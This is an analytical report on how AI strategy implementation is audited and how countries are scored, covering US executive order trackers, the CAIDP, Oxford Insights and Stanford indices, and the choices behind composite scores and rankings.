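The 2022 audit covered a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The United States had no single document called a national AI strategy, but politicians had described all three as central to the country's AI policy. Lawrence and colleagues found 45 requirements they could assess, and set the cutoff at 23 November 2022.

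Their abstract reports that they could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements as implemented. That is true, but the detailed tables at the back of the paper give a much lower figure, 12 of 45, or 27%. The summary table in the main text has two column headings the wrong way round, so anyone relying on it would think the figure was 16%. Adding up the detailed tables by type of requirement gives these results:

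| Type of requirement | Total | Implemented | Not implemented | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result by a set date | 26 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Result with no date | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Continuing duty | 15 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

Agencies had verifiably implemented about a quarter of the requirements with deadlines and about a quarter of those without, but all the recorded failures were among requirements with deadlines. Without a deadline, an agency could hardly be marked as failing, because it could always say the work was still going on. A government could therefore get a better score by leaving deadlines out of its strategy.

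The researchers scored agencies leniently and counted late results as implemented. One was a report on cloud computing for AI research that appeared 16 months after its deadline. Agencies did worst on the AI in Government Act, missing all four deadlines, including one for a plan to create a federal job category for AI specialists.

The rules for the other two statuses overlap. A requirement with a deadline and no public sign of completion could count as "not implemented" or "not known". The researchers often chose "not known" when the law had not required anyone to publish the result, but another team might have been stricter. If that team had counted all 12 "not known" requirements with deadlines as "not implemented", the "not implemented" total would have risen from 7 to 19, or 42% of all requirements. The share verified as implemented would have stayed at 27%, so that figure is safer to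 quote.

Lawrence and colleagues looked more closely at two requirements. The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. It did not list those agencies, and when the researchers asked a member of the responsible committee for a list, they got no answer. They drew up their own list of 41 and found plans from only five, so 36 agencies (88%) had apparently not complied. That percentage depends on the list, and would be 75% if the order covered only 20 agencies, including those five.

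The other requirement was for agencies to publish an inventory of the ways they used AI. It was also unclear whether a body like the Federal Aviation Administration needed its own inventory or could rely on its parent, the Department of Transportation. The researchers therefore calculated the share without a published inventory in several ways:

| Agencies included | Sub-agencies counted separately | Parent agencies only |
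|---|---|---|
| All | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| More than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Already known to use AI | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The bottom row is the fairest test because an agency that doesn't use AI has nothing to list, and the order did not clearly require it to publish an empty inventory. The paper's statement that nearly half of agencies had failed to comply also comes from this row.

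Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of staff, expertise and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. This is plausible, but a tracker records only whether agencies did something, not why, and the paper acknowledges other explanations. President Trump signed the inventory order in December 2020, after losing the election, and officials may have expected it not to last.

### Checking the White House's claims

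Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, was a much larger test. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) introduced a tracker of the order's 150 requirements within three weeks. This time the White House published its own progress reports, so the researchers could compare the government's claims with public evidence, one requirement at a time.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) defines the three statuses. "Implemented" means public evidence other than the White House fact sheet is enough to show full implementation. "In progress" covers work that is partly done, has advanced to an unclear extent, or has to continue. "Not verifiably implemented" means the researchers found no conclusive evidence that the agency had finished.

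A pilot programme to provide computing power for research counted as implemented because it had a working website and announcements from several participants. The State Department had started a trial of visa renewal interviews inside the United States. The researchers marked that task as in progress because the order also called for enough visa appointments for AI experts in the future.

The White House said agencies had completed all 21 requirements due in the first 90 days. Three months later, it said they had completed all 69 due in the first 180 days, including those 21. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* gives the results of the second check.

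| | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, according to the White House | 21 | 69 |
| Verified as implemented | 11 (52%) | 49 (71%) |
| In progress | 8 (38%) | 11 (16%) |
| No conclusive evidence | 2 (10%) | 9 (13%) |

The share of tasks that the researchers could verify rose considerably, although many were new. They found no evidence that the White House had invented anything. Most of the disagreement at 90 days was over whether agencies had finished tasks they had clearly begun.

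The researchers also looked for wider improvement since the 2022 audit, which helped prompt hearings in Congress in 2023. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had published either a plan for complying with new rules on AI use or a statement that they didn't use AI, compared with the 12% that had published the earlier regulatory plans.

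The comparison makes the later effort look slightly better than it was, because the earlier group of 41 included small bodies such as the Federal Maritime Commission. With smaller agencies included, and sub-agencies counted as covered by their parent agencies, 55 of 86 (64%) had published something by October 2024. The improvement was still large, and clearer instructions probably helped.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and Stanford stopped updating its tracker. The last statuses date from 18 June 2024, about five weeks before the order's 270-day deadline for a group of tasks. The tracker's final table therefore can't show how much of the order agencies had carried out when Trump rescinded it.

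### Trump's AI Action Plan

The Trump administration released its replacement, America's AI Action Plan, in July 2025. It mostly recommends actions and sets few deadlines, so it is harder to audit than an executive order. CSET noted that Trump signed three executive orders at the launch to put some of the recommendations into effect.

The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists 103 recommendations and gives their status on 27 August 2026:

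| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

"Completed" here means that the administration had finished a public output, such as a document or programme, not that the policy had worked.

The recommendations on computing power show why so many items count as partial. The National Science Foundation reported that its shared computing programme had supported more than 600 research teams. The plan had also proposed a financial market where people could buy computing time now or for later delivery, but the Wilson Center found no such federal market.

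Exports were at an earlier stage. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to a programme for selling American AI systems abroad, but had not publicly named any packages for support. The Energy Department had chosen four federal sites for the first round of data centres, but it had already identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, before the plan. A tracker can therefore show that a recommendation is being carried out without showing that the plan caused it.

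CSET (2025) built a tracker of the same plan for a different purpose. For each recommendation, it lists who is responsible, who should support them, and what type of action the plan calls for, but not whether anyone has done the work. In April 2026, the page still listed 6 November 2025 as its last data update, almost ten months before the Wilson Center's cutoff.

A table of responsibilities doesn't go out of date as fast as a table of progress, and it can reveal problems before any work is due. In November 2025 CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory published several CSET analysts' answers to questions about the plan (ETO 2025). Jessica Ji pointed out that the plan gave many security tasks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already had a long list of priorities and might struggle to do them all. By August 2026 the center had published evaluations of several Chinese models,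 and the Wilson Center considered this one of the more advanced parts of the plan, though that doesn't show that the center had kept up with its other tasks.

CSET's table helps officials decide which agency to question, and the Wilson Center's helps them decide what to ask. To use both, they would have to match entries between the two tables, which may divide the plan differently.

### Turning statuses into a score

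A table of 103 rows is too long for a headline, so people reduce it to a percentage. To calculate it, they first have to decide how to count unfinished work.

| Audit | Strict score | Broader score | Broadest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson Center, August 2026 | 7% completed | 59% completed or partly implemented | 68% with any progress |
| Stanford, 90 days | 52% verified as implemented | 90% implemented or in progress | 100% according to the White House |
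| Stanford, 180 days | 71% verified as implemented | 87% implemented or in progress | 100% according to the White House |

The scores in each row are all correct and describe the same work. A critic of Trump could say that his administration had completed only 7% of its plan after a year, while a supporter could say that it had made progress on more than two-thirds. Counting each partly implemented recommendation as half done would produce a score of 33% in the Wilson Center's audit, but nobody has shown that these recommendations are half finished on average.

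Stanford HAI has used two headline figures for the 90-day check. In a February 2024 article, it counted work in progress and described a "90 percent success rate". Its later summary page, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, reports that the researchers could confirm only 52% of the tasks. The 52% figure is a better test of the White House's claim that the tasks were complete, while the 90% figure is a reasonable measure of how much work had begun.

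The choice of which commitments to include can matter just as much. At 180 days, Stanford had verified 36% of all requirements (54 of 150), but 71% of those due by then. The higher figure is a fairer measure of punctuality because the lower one counts tasks that were not yet due against agencies.

Stanford's 71% and the Wilson Center's 7% measure different things, so they don't show that Biden's officials were ten times as effective. Stanford's figure covers tasks that were due and that the White House said were finished. The Wilson Center's covers a whole plan, including construction work that nobody could finish in a year. The two teams also defined completion differently. To compare the administrations fairly, one team would need to score similar commitments by the same rules after the same length of time.

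There is also no agreed number of commitments. The OECD's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI policies, includes a summary submitted by the US government's contact point that counts "over 90 Federal policy actions". The Wilson Center counts 103. The total would be higher still if each agency had its own row for every joint action.

The difference between 90 and 103 has little direct effect on the completion rate, since seven completed items would be 8% of 90. How the researchers divide recommendations into rows matters more. If a recommendation asks an agency to publish guidance and train its staff, and the agency has only published the guidance, a single row would count it as partly implemented, while two rows would count one success and one failure. In Stanford's tracker, the White House used the same two sentences as evidence for two rows, the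 reporting rule for AI developers and a similar rule for owners of large computing clusters. If the order had put both rules in a single paragraph, the government would have claimed one success instead of two.

Percentages also treat all commitments as equally important, so a request for public comments counts as much as a national programme to train workers. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and published every row so that readers could choose their own weights. They added that agencies had not met several of the most important requirements, so a weighted score might have been even lower.

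The *AI Opportunities Action Plan dashboard* (2026) gives the UK government's own account of its progress on each action. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the government had met 38 of its 50 commitments after a year, but only half of those on regulation. The breakdown by subject is more useful than the total for finding where the plan is stuck. Outsiders would still have to check the government's evidence, as Stanford did with the White House fact sheets.

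### Secret work and missing evidence

Agencies have good reasons not to publish some of their work. Biden's order required agencies to assess the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water, and the Department of Homeland Security did not release the details. Even a list of the agencies that had not finished could have shown an attacker where to look. The Wilson Center likewise noted that some of the biosecurity work in Trump's plan might not be public.

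Other gaps are harder to excuse. The White House said in its fact sheet that the Department of Transportation had set up a new working group on AI, but Stanford's researchers found no specific information about it elsewhere, even though announcing a working group would not normally endanger anyone.

The more likely an agency is to announce a completed task, the more strongly a missing announcement suggests that the task hasn't been done. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that an agency has completed a task. If agencies announce such work 90% of the time, finding no announcement should lower that chance to about 9%. If they announce it only 20% of the time, the chance should fall only to about 44%. A missing announcement is therefore strong evidence that a new grant programme doesn't exist yet, but very weak evidence that a classified assessment hasn't been done.

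The Wilson Center's labels do not make this distinction because they have no status for a recommendation that nobody has acted on. The 33 "not publicly verifiable" items could therefore include some that agencies ignored and others that they completed in secret. Stanford's tracker of Biden's order had the same limitation. The 2022 audit handled this better by separating "not implemented" from "not known", although its rules overlapped.

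Auditors can handle the uncertainty by calculating the lowest and highest possible completion rates. The Wilson Center's rate is 7% if none of its 33 unverifiable recommendations is complete and 39% if all of them are. The range for the 2022 audit is 27% to 84%. These ranges are too wide for ranking governments, but even the top of the Wilson Center's range is below half.

People with access to internal records may reach a more favourable result. Wang and colleagues report that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 13 requirements of Biden's order and found all of them fully implemented. Those 13 concerned management and hiring and were due by March 2024, so the result is little evidence about the rest of the order. Still, it suggests that outsiders' figures are better read as the minimum a government has done than as an estimate of the total.

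### Commitments that a document can satisfy

The Wilson Center found the most progress on recommendations that a department could meet by issuing an "administrative artifact", the Wilson Center's term for items such as guidance, a request for information or a call for grant applications. It found the least progress on those that required construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. Agencies had chosen infrastructure sites and opened funding competitions, but the Wilson Center found no completed data centres or new electricity supply that it could attribute to the plan.

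Timing explains part of this pattern. A department usually has to ask for comments before it changes a rule and invite bids before it builds anything, so an audit after one year will find a lot of consultation papers and calls for bids. The same result after three years would be much more worrying.

But trackers can also encourage officials to produce documents for their own sake. The US Department of Energy published one of the five AI regulatory plans that Lawrence and colleagues found in 2022. It wrote "None" in every section, yet it counts as having complied, as does the Department of Health and Human Services, which listed 11 relevant laws, 12 priority uses of AI and 10 obstacles.

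Inventories had the same problem. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no relevant uses of AI in its inventory, although an earlier study had found at least one. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory left out a face recognition system that its border agency uses to check travellers, even though the agency had a public website about it.

After the first version of the Stanford findings came out in December 2022, at least eight agencies published inventories or explained why they had none. Lawrence and colleagues welcomed this but warned that a measure stops being reliable once agencies treat it as the goal. An inventory that an agency produces to avoid embarrassment may still help the public, but it is weaker evidence that the agency manages its AI well.

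Appointments can be a formality too. The Biden administration required agencies to name a chief AI officer, and Wang and colleagues found that 71 of the 80 officers they could identify already held another senior post. Holding both roles can make sense in a small agency with little AI to oversee, but officers in some larger agencies acknowledged that the work would benefit from someone doing it full time. A tracker that only recorded whether an agency had named an officer would miss this difference.

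Researchers can reduce the problem by reading the documents instead of just counting them. Wang and colleagues checked 42 agencies' compliance plans against 18 criteria. Twenty-five agencies reported developing internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 had set up safeguards and oversight for its use, and nine explained how they were putting those safeguards into practice.

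## Scoring and ranking countries

Line-item trackers check each government against its own promises, so their results are hard to compare across countries. Country indices score many governments against the same standard and usually rank them. CAIDP's AI and Democratic Values Index is the closest to a strategy audit, because it rates governments on what they have signed, published and put into law. Most other indices measure how much AI a country produces or how well prepared it is to use AI.

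### CAIDP's 12 metrics

CAIDP's researchers answer the same 12 questions about every country. Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, lists them as they stood in the 2025 edition:

| | Metric | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Endorsed the OECD/G20 AI Principles | Endorsing a text |
| 2 | Implements the OECD AI Principles | Practice |
| 3 | Endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Endorsing a text |
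| 4 | Implements the Universal Declaration | Practice |
| 5 | Lets the public take a meaningful part in making AI policy | Practice |
| 6 | Makes its AI policy documents readily available | Practice |
| 7 | Has an independent agency or mechanism to oversee AI | An institution |
| 8 | Names fairness, accountability, transparency, the rule of law and fundamental rights as goals of its AI policy | The wording of a policy |
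| 9 | Gives people a legal right to algorithmic transparency | A law |
| 10 | Endorsed the Council of Europe's AI treaty | Endorsing a text |
| 11 | Implements UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Practice |
| 12 | Endorsed the Global Privacy Assembly's resolutions on AI | Endorsing a text |

The OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies, and the Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and the Global Privacy Assembly brings together national data protection authorities. Algorithmic transparency means people can find out the logic and data behind an automated decision about them.

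CAIDP gives 1 point for each "yes", 0.5 for each "partly" and 0 for each "no". It adds these up to a score from 0 to 12 and sorts the countries into five tiers, with Tier I at the top. Marc Rotenberg, who founded and runs CAIDP, presented the latest results in May 2026. His slides in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) list public participation twice and omit the policy goals in row 8, apparently by mistake.

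The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) published the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* in 2020. It covered 30 countries, most of them chosen for the size of their economies, and a research team of 23 volunteers compiled it in a few months. The sixth edition, published in 2026, covers 90 countries in 1,739 pages. Its 1,483 contributors are volunteers whom CAIDP trains in its AI policy clinics.

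That is about 16 people per country, so CAIDP can draw on far more languages and local knowledge than its own staff have. But the difference between "yes" and "partly" is often a matter of opinion, and the editors have to get people working on 90 countries to apply the same standard. CAIDP could test how consistent the scoring is by having two groups score the same country separately and publishing how often they agreed.

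Six countries are in Tier I in 2026: Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. France and Germany are in Tier II, the United States is in Tier III, and China, India and Russia are in Tier IV. Rotenberg called the US placing a significant downgrade and attributed it to the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI and the country's withdrawal from international bodies and commitments. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that state laws may have kept the country in the middle of the ranking. If so, the US score partly reflects laws that the national government did not pass.

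The United States was also in Tier III in the first edition, with 7.5 points. Being in the same tier in both editions does not show that nothing changed in between, because CAIDP has replaced some of the metrics and tiers are relative. In the first edition, CAIDP set the tiers so that Tier III was the middle of the distribution. Under that rule, a country can drop a tier without changing its policies if enough others improve or if countries new to the index score well.

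### What a high score means

CAIDP recognised the main difficulty from the start: "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much." A government earns points on four of the 12 metrics by endorsing a text, and on row 8 by the wording of its policy. A country that endorsed all four texts and earned only "partly" on the other eight metrics would score 8 out of 12.

Endorsement also depends on which organisations a country can join. In the first edition, Saudi Arabia scored 6.0 and Taiwan 5.5, which put Saudi Arabia in Tier III and Taiwan in Tier IV. Saudi Arabia received a full point for endorsing the OECD/G20 principles as a G20 member. Taiwan belongs to neither group and received no points. Without that metric, Taiwan would have led by 5.5 to 5.0. The metric for endorsing the Universal Declaration hardly separates countries, because almost all of them have endorsed it.

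Some of the implementation metrics are also indirect. In the first edition, every country subject to EU data protection law or the Council of Europe's updated privacy convention got full marks for algorithmic transparency. CAIDP deferred the question of whether people in those countries could use their right to transparency in practice.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) relies on Freedom House to score countries' human rights practice. Freedom House is an American organisation that classifies countries as free, partly free or not free. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) introduced this rule to make scores more consistent, and it prevents volunteers from scoring some governments more leniently than others. But Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties in general, so an election or a crackdown on protest can change a country's AI score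 even when its AI policy has stayed the same.

In the same edition, CAIDP gave Canada, France, Japan and South Korea full marks for implementing the OECD principles because they were "central to the development and implementation" of the framework. It had given no country full marks on this question in the first edition because it judged that none had fully implemented the principles. Helping to write the principles is poor evidence of following them. Full marks gave each of the four countries half a point more than a "partly" would have, which can be enough to change a country's tier.

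Canada is in Tier I although its main AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, failed to pass Parliament. Yoder and Randolph (2025) reported the bill's failure and named Canada among the five leading countries in *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*. The placing is consistent with the rules, because none of the 12 metrics measures whether a country has passed a general law on AI. Rotenberg attributed it to Canada's privacy law, its rules on automated decisions in government and its signature of the AI treaty. His slides also count the bill among Canada's strengths, in one place as still "in progress", but elsewhere report that it failed.

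### Campaigning for a treaty and scoring it

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) helped draft the Council of Europe's AI treaty and runs a campaign, AI-Treaty-Now, to get countries to join it. The first recommendation in its index, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), is global support for the treaty. Yoder and Randolph, the index's editor and CAIDP's associate director, wrote that the treaty would be central to CAIDP's advocacy that year. CAIDP's researchers also give governments a point in the index for joining the treaty.

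Whether a country has signed the treaty is a public fact, which leaves little room for bias in the answer, but the choice of question could still introduce some. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. When the text was finished, the European director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) expressed a similar regret in the group's *statement on AI Committee draft recommendation for Council of Europe AI Treaty*, that the treaty did not fully cover AI in the private sector. Another group with the same concern might have given the point for domestic rules on companies instead.

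A country can also remain a signatory after its government loses interest. The United States signed in 2024 under President Biden, and Rotenberg still counts it among the 45 signatories, although he thinks the Trump administration has effectively abandoned the commitment.

The first edition had a closer link of this kind. One of its metrics was support for the Social Contract for the Age of AI, a set of aspirations from the Boston Global Forum. Michael Dukakis, the former governor of Massachusetts, founded both the forum and the institute that then housed CAIDP. Countries had no formal way to endorse the Social Contract or another set of guidelines in the index, so none could score more than "partly" on either. No country could get full marks for implementing the OECD principles either, so the highest possible score was 10.5, which Germany received. CAIDP has since dropped the Social Contract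 and the other guidelines from its metrics.

### CAIDP's defence of its method

CAIDP responds to criticism by saying that it scores what governments have verifiably done, using legal texts, official documents and other primary sources. It takes its standards from international agreements instead of inventing its own. It also admitted in the first edition that every survey has some bias in its focus and the way it frames questions, and that there was far more information about governments' intentions than about their actions.

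This is a good defence of the metrics on endorsement and law, but a weaker one for "meaningful" public participation, where the first edition chose between "yes" and "partly" based on the quality of the opportunity to participate. Rotenberg said countries that exclude civil society cannot reach Tier I, but under the published scoring a "no" on participation lowers a country's score by only one point out of 12. Britain got a "no" on participation in the first edition and still finished in Tier II.

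CAIDP also publishes its answers, so readers can check the totals. In the first edition, Russia's 12 answers add up to 6.0, but the table gives 5.0. The correct total would have moved Russia from Tier IV to Tier III, level with Saudi Arabia, Israel and Singapore. Italy's answers add up to 9.5, not 9.0, and Poland and Turkey have different totals in the table of answers and the ranking. These mistakes are six years old and CAIDP has revised its scores several times since, so they don't show that the 2026 results are wrong. But small differences in score can move a country between tiers. Taiwan would have reached Tier III if one answer had been "yes" instead of "partly".

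CAIDP's country reports are more useful than its tiers for someone who wants to know what a government has done. They describe the laws, agencies and disputes behind each answer and cite sources. A reader who disagrees with an answer can change it and recalculate the score.

### How a composite index works

CAIDP's index is a simple example of a composite index, a single score made by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators. Because each question has only three possible answers, the index requires few of the technical choices involved in combining patents, internet speeds and opinion surveys.

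The indicators come in different units, so the makers first put them on a common scale. A usual method is:

rescaled value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

On each measure, the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1. If AI papers per million people range from 100 to 900, a country with 500 gets 0.5. The makers of an index must also choose whether to count papers per person or in total. Totals favour China, India and the United States, while figures per person favour places like Singapore. Tortoise Media, a British news company, combines the two in its Global AI Index.

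Then the makers choose how much each indicator counts and how to combine them. Suppose an index has two indicators, research and oversight. Country A scores 0.9 for research and 0.3 for oversight, while Country B scores 0.5 for research and 0.6 for oversight.

| Method | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| Average with 40% for research, 60% for oversight | 0.54 | 0.56 | B |
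| Geometric mean with equal weights | 0.52 | 0.55 | B |

Country A ranks ahead only if research is given a weight above about 43%. The data can't show whether it should be, because choosing weights is a judgment about what matters.

The geometric mean multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, which penalises uneven results. With an ordinary average, A's research makes up for much of its poor oversight. That might be reasonable for two kinds of computing equipment, since a country with plenty of one may need less of the other. CAIDP's scoring lets a country make up for having no independent regulator by endorsing a treaty, which is harder to accept.

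Rescaling can also change the order of two countries whose own results have not changed. Suppose the research scale starts at zero and a new country joins the index with twice the previous maximum for research. Every other country's research score halves, so A has 0.45 for research and 0.3 for the other indicator, while B has 0.25 and 0.6. With equal weights, B now leads by 0.425 to 0.375.

Missing data can matter more than any of this. If A stopped publishing its figures on oversight, an index that averaged only the available indicators would raise its score from 0.60 to 0.90, while one that counted missing data as zero would cut it to 0.45. Many index makers fill the gap with an estimate from similar countries, which is usually fairer but hides that the true figure is unknown. In its first edition, CAIDP gave zero for unclear answers and offered to raise the score if evidence appeared.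 That encourages governments to publish, but it treats secrecy as inaction. Careful line-item trackers avoid this by marking commitments that lack public evidence as unknown.

An index that uses equal weights at every stage of its calculation can still give some indicators more influence than others on the final score. Oxford Insights, a British company that advises governments on AI, produces the Government AI Readiness Index. According to Puerta Pereira, its 2024 edition averaged the indicators within each of ten groups, then the groups within each of three pillars, and finally the pillars. Having a national AI strategy was the only indicator in its group, and its pillar had four groups, so it made up one twelfth (8.3%) of the total score. Data protection law shared its group with four other indicators and made up only 1.7%, so a government could gain five times as much by publishing a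 strategy as by passing a privacy law.

### What the other indices measure

Until its 2025 edition, Oxford Insights' index measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. It now measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 edition covers 195 countries and uses 69 indicators in six pillars, from computing infrastructure to resilience against AI's risks.

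Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool measures how much AI activity a country has. It covers 36 countries and combines 42 indicators, such as research papers, patents, notable models, private investment and hiring, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Parli, Etchemendy and colleagues, 2024). A panel of experts at the AI Index chose the weights. Many of the indicators are national totals, which gives large countries an advantage.

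The Global Center on AI Governance's Global Index on Responsible AI is closer in purpose to CAIDP's index. It covers 138 countries and 19 subjects, including children's rights, public procurement and bias. For each subject, researchers look for government rules, government action and work by outside groups such as universities and charities. They then adjust the scores using other data on how effective each country's institutions are. This should reduce the credit for rules that exist only on paper, though a general adjustment can't show which rules a government enforces. Puerta Pereira notes that the results still reflect commitments and policies more than how people use AI.

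*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces another governance index, produced by four research bodies in Beijing. One of the four is part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. CAIDP's authors are campaigners, and Oxford Insights has governments as clients, so none of these producers is entirely detached from the governments or policies it scores.

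The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 countries, shows how indirectly an index can measure its subject. Its indicators include the number of fixed telephone lines, the reliability of the post and the average import tariff. These may help indicate whether an economy can absorb new technology, but a country could improve on all of them without using any AI. The advantage is that such figures exist for almost every country, while good data on AI exist for a few dozen.

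Indices also use data from one another. *Data Critique*, a page on a University of California, Los Angeles site, lists the sources of the 2024 Oxford Insights index, which include a World Economic Forum survey of business executives and several other indices, such as those on internet access and mobile connections. The IMF's index also uses World Economic Forum data, along with figures from the UN and its telecommunications agency that Oxford Insights used too. If the two indices agree about a country, that is weaker confirmation than it seems, because an error in a shared source would affect both.

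### Where the same countries rank

The indices give very different pictures of the same four countries:

| Country | CAIDP, 2026 | Oxford Insights, 2025 | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tier III | 1st | 1st |
| United Kingdom | Tier I | 3rd | Below 3rd |
| China | Tier IV | 8th | 2nd |
| India | Tier IV | 27th | 3rd |

Most of these differences follow from what each index measures. The United States has the most AI investment and many of the leading companies, which count heavily in Stanford's index but not at all in CAIDP's. India has a lot of AI activity in total, but less infrastructure and a smaller AI industry than the countries at the top of the Oxford Insights ranking. Either government could accurately cite the result that is more favorable to it.

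Ranks also don't show how far apart countries are. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the Stanford scores as 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for third-placed India, which is little more than a quarter of the American score.

Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* placed Britain third a year earlier. India may well have gained ground, but Stanford also revised its indicators for the new edition (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*). To separate the two causes, someone would have to calculate both years' scores with the same indicators.

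Switzerland is a harder case because CAIDP and Oxford Insights both claim to assess its policy. It is in CAIDP's top tier, but its Oxford Insights score for policy capacity is 39 out of 100, below Cuba's 46.5 and far below Egypt's 100. Few people would conclude from these scores that Cuba's government makes better policy than Switzerland's. Countries score well on policy capacity if they have a clear national vision for AI, backed by resources and international cooperation. A country that deals with AI mainly through existing laws and agencies could score badly and still protect its citizens well.

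China's position is also uncertain because its government discloses little about its projects and outsiders can get little data on how it uses AI. Iida and colleagues think their index probably ranks China too low as a result. The pillar scores support this. China scores 49 for public sector adoption, by far the lowest in the top 20 and well below Bhutan's 73 and Uganda's 71. China's public sector is much more likely to use a lot of AI that the researchers couldn't see than to lag behind Bhutan's.

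### Testing how firm a ranking is

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices to see which results stay the same. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* lets users do this by changing the weights on its website. A reader who thinks patents are a poor measure of a country's AI can set their weight to zero and see how the ranking changes. This is better than a fixed list, although few people who read a headline about their country's rank will try it.

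Oxford Insights publishes all six pillar scores for every country, so a reader can test its ranking with a spreadsheet. The pillars evidently do not have equal weights in the 2025 edition: Denmark's six scores average 80.0 and Germany's 78.6, but Germany is 6th and Denmark 11th. Averaging the pillars equally gives these positions:

| Country | Published rank | Rank with equal pillar weights |
|---|---|---|
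| United States | 1 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| China | 8 | 12 |
| Denmark | 11 | 5 |
| Canada | 12 | 13 |

Giving the pillars equal weight does not change the top three. The order below them depends heavily on the weights because the scores are so close: less than four points separate the United Kingdom in third place from China in twelfth. China drops under equal weights because its best results relative to other countries are in infrastructure and in the development and spread of AI, where only the United States scores higher, and the published ranking seems to give those pillars more weight.

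One doubtful input, China's score for public sector adoption, matters even more. If it were 78.6, the same as Canada's, instead of 49, China would rank third with equal weights instead of twelfth. China can fairly be placed somewhere in the top 12 or so, but the index isn't precise enough to give its exact rank.

### Why governments care about their rank

Governments publicise good results quickly. *+14 spots in a year* (2025), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, celebrated the country's rise to 40th place in the Oxford Insights index. It also described a score of 99.63 as a "record level of digitalization of government services", which makes an index score sound like the share of services available online. Kazakhstan's AI ministry drew attention to a rise of 16 places to 60th, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness*.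 Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Egypt rose 14 places to 51st. Egypt's score rose only from 55.6 to 57.5.

All three countries compared ranks produced by different methods. The 2025 edition had a new research question, new pillars and many more indicators, so nobody can tell from the two ranks how much the governments had improved. The same problem applies to China's jump from 23rd to 8th.

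The December scores were also wrong, and Oxford Insights replaced the report in January 2026. Ukraine moved to 41st, Egypt to 52nd and Kazakhstan to 58th. The Philippines had the largest change of the countries mentioned here, moving up six places from 49th to 43rd. Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026) had reported the uncorrected rank as a rise of seven places.

A written target is better evidence than publicity that a government changes its policies to raise its rank in an index. CAIDP noted that Thailand's digital government plan for 2017 to 2021 set a goal of reaching the world's top 25 in an open data index. Such a target gives officials a reason to work on whatever the index measures, even if the country needs something else more. Officials seeking a higher rank in the Oxford Insights index under its 2024 weights would have started by publishing an AI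 strategy.

Ranking organisations offer governments another way to improve their rank. Iida and colleagues invite countries to send evidence of their work for the next edition. This can correct mistakes, especially where documents are hard to find or not in English. But it also favours governments with staff to spare, and a country that sends a well-organised file may overtake one that has done more but sent nothing.

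Individual indicators can still guide officials. *What is the "Government AI Readiness Index"?*, from the Philippines' state policy research institute, PIDS, uses an earlier edition this way. It traces the country's 65th place in 2023 to declines in infrastructure, human capital and the representativeness of its data, despite perfect marks for its AI vision and privacy laws. PIDS recommended more broadband and data centres, independent management of open data, and training in AI skills. These recommendations don't depend on the index's weights, and officials can check each one against the country's own statistics before spending money.

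## Testing whether a strategy changes results

A government can carry out every item in its AI strategy without improving public services. To find out whether a strategy worked, researchers trace how inputs lead to outputs and then to outcomes. Inputs are resources such as money, staff and computers. Outputs are what agencies produce with them, such as guidance, a training course or a new software tool. Outcomes are changes in the world, such as a shorter wait for a planning decision. The Wilson Center found that American agencies had mostly produced documents. Documents and finished tools are both outputs, and producing them doesn't show that anyone's work or life has improved.

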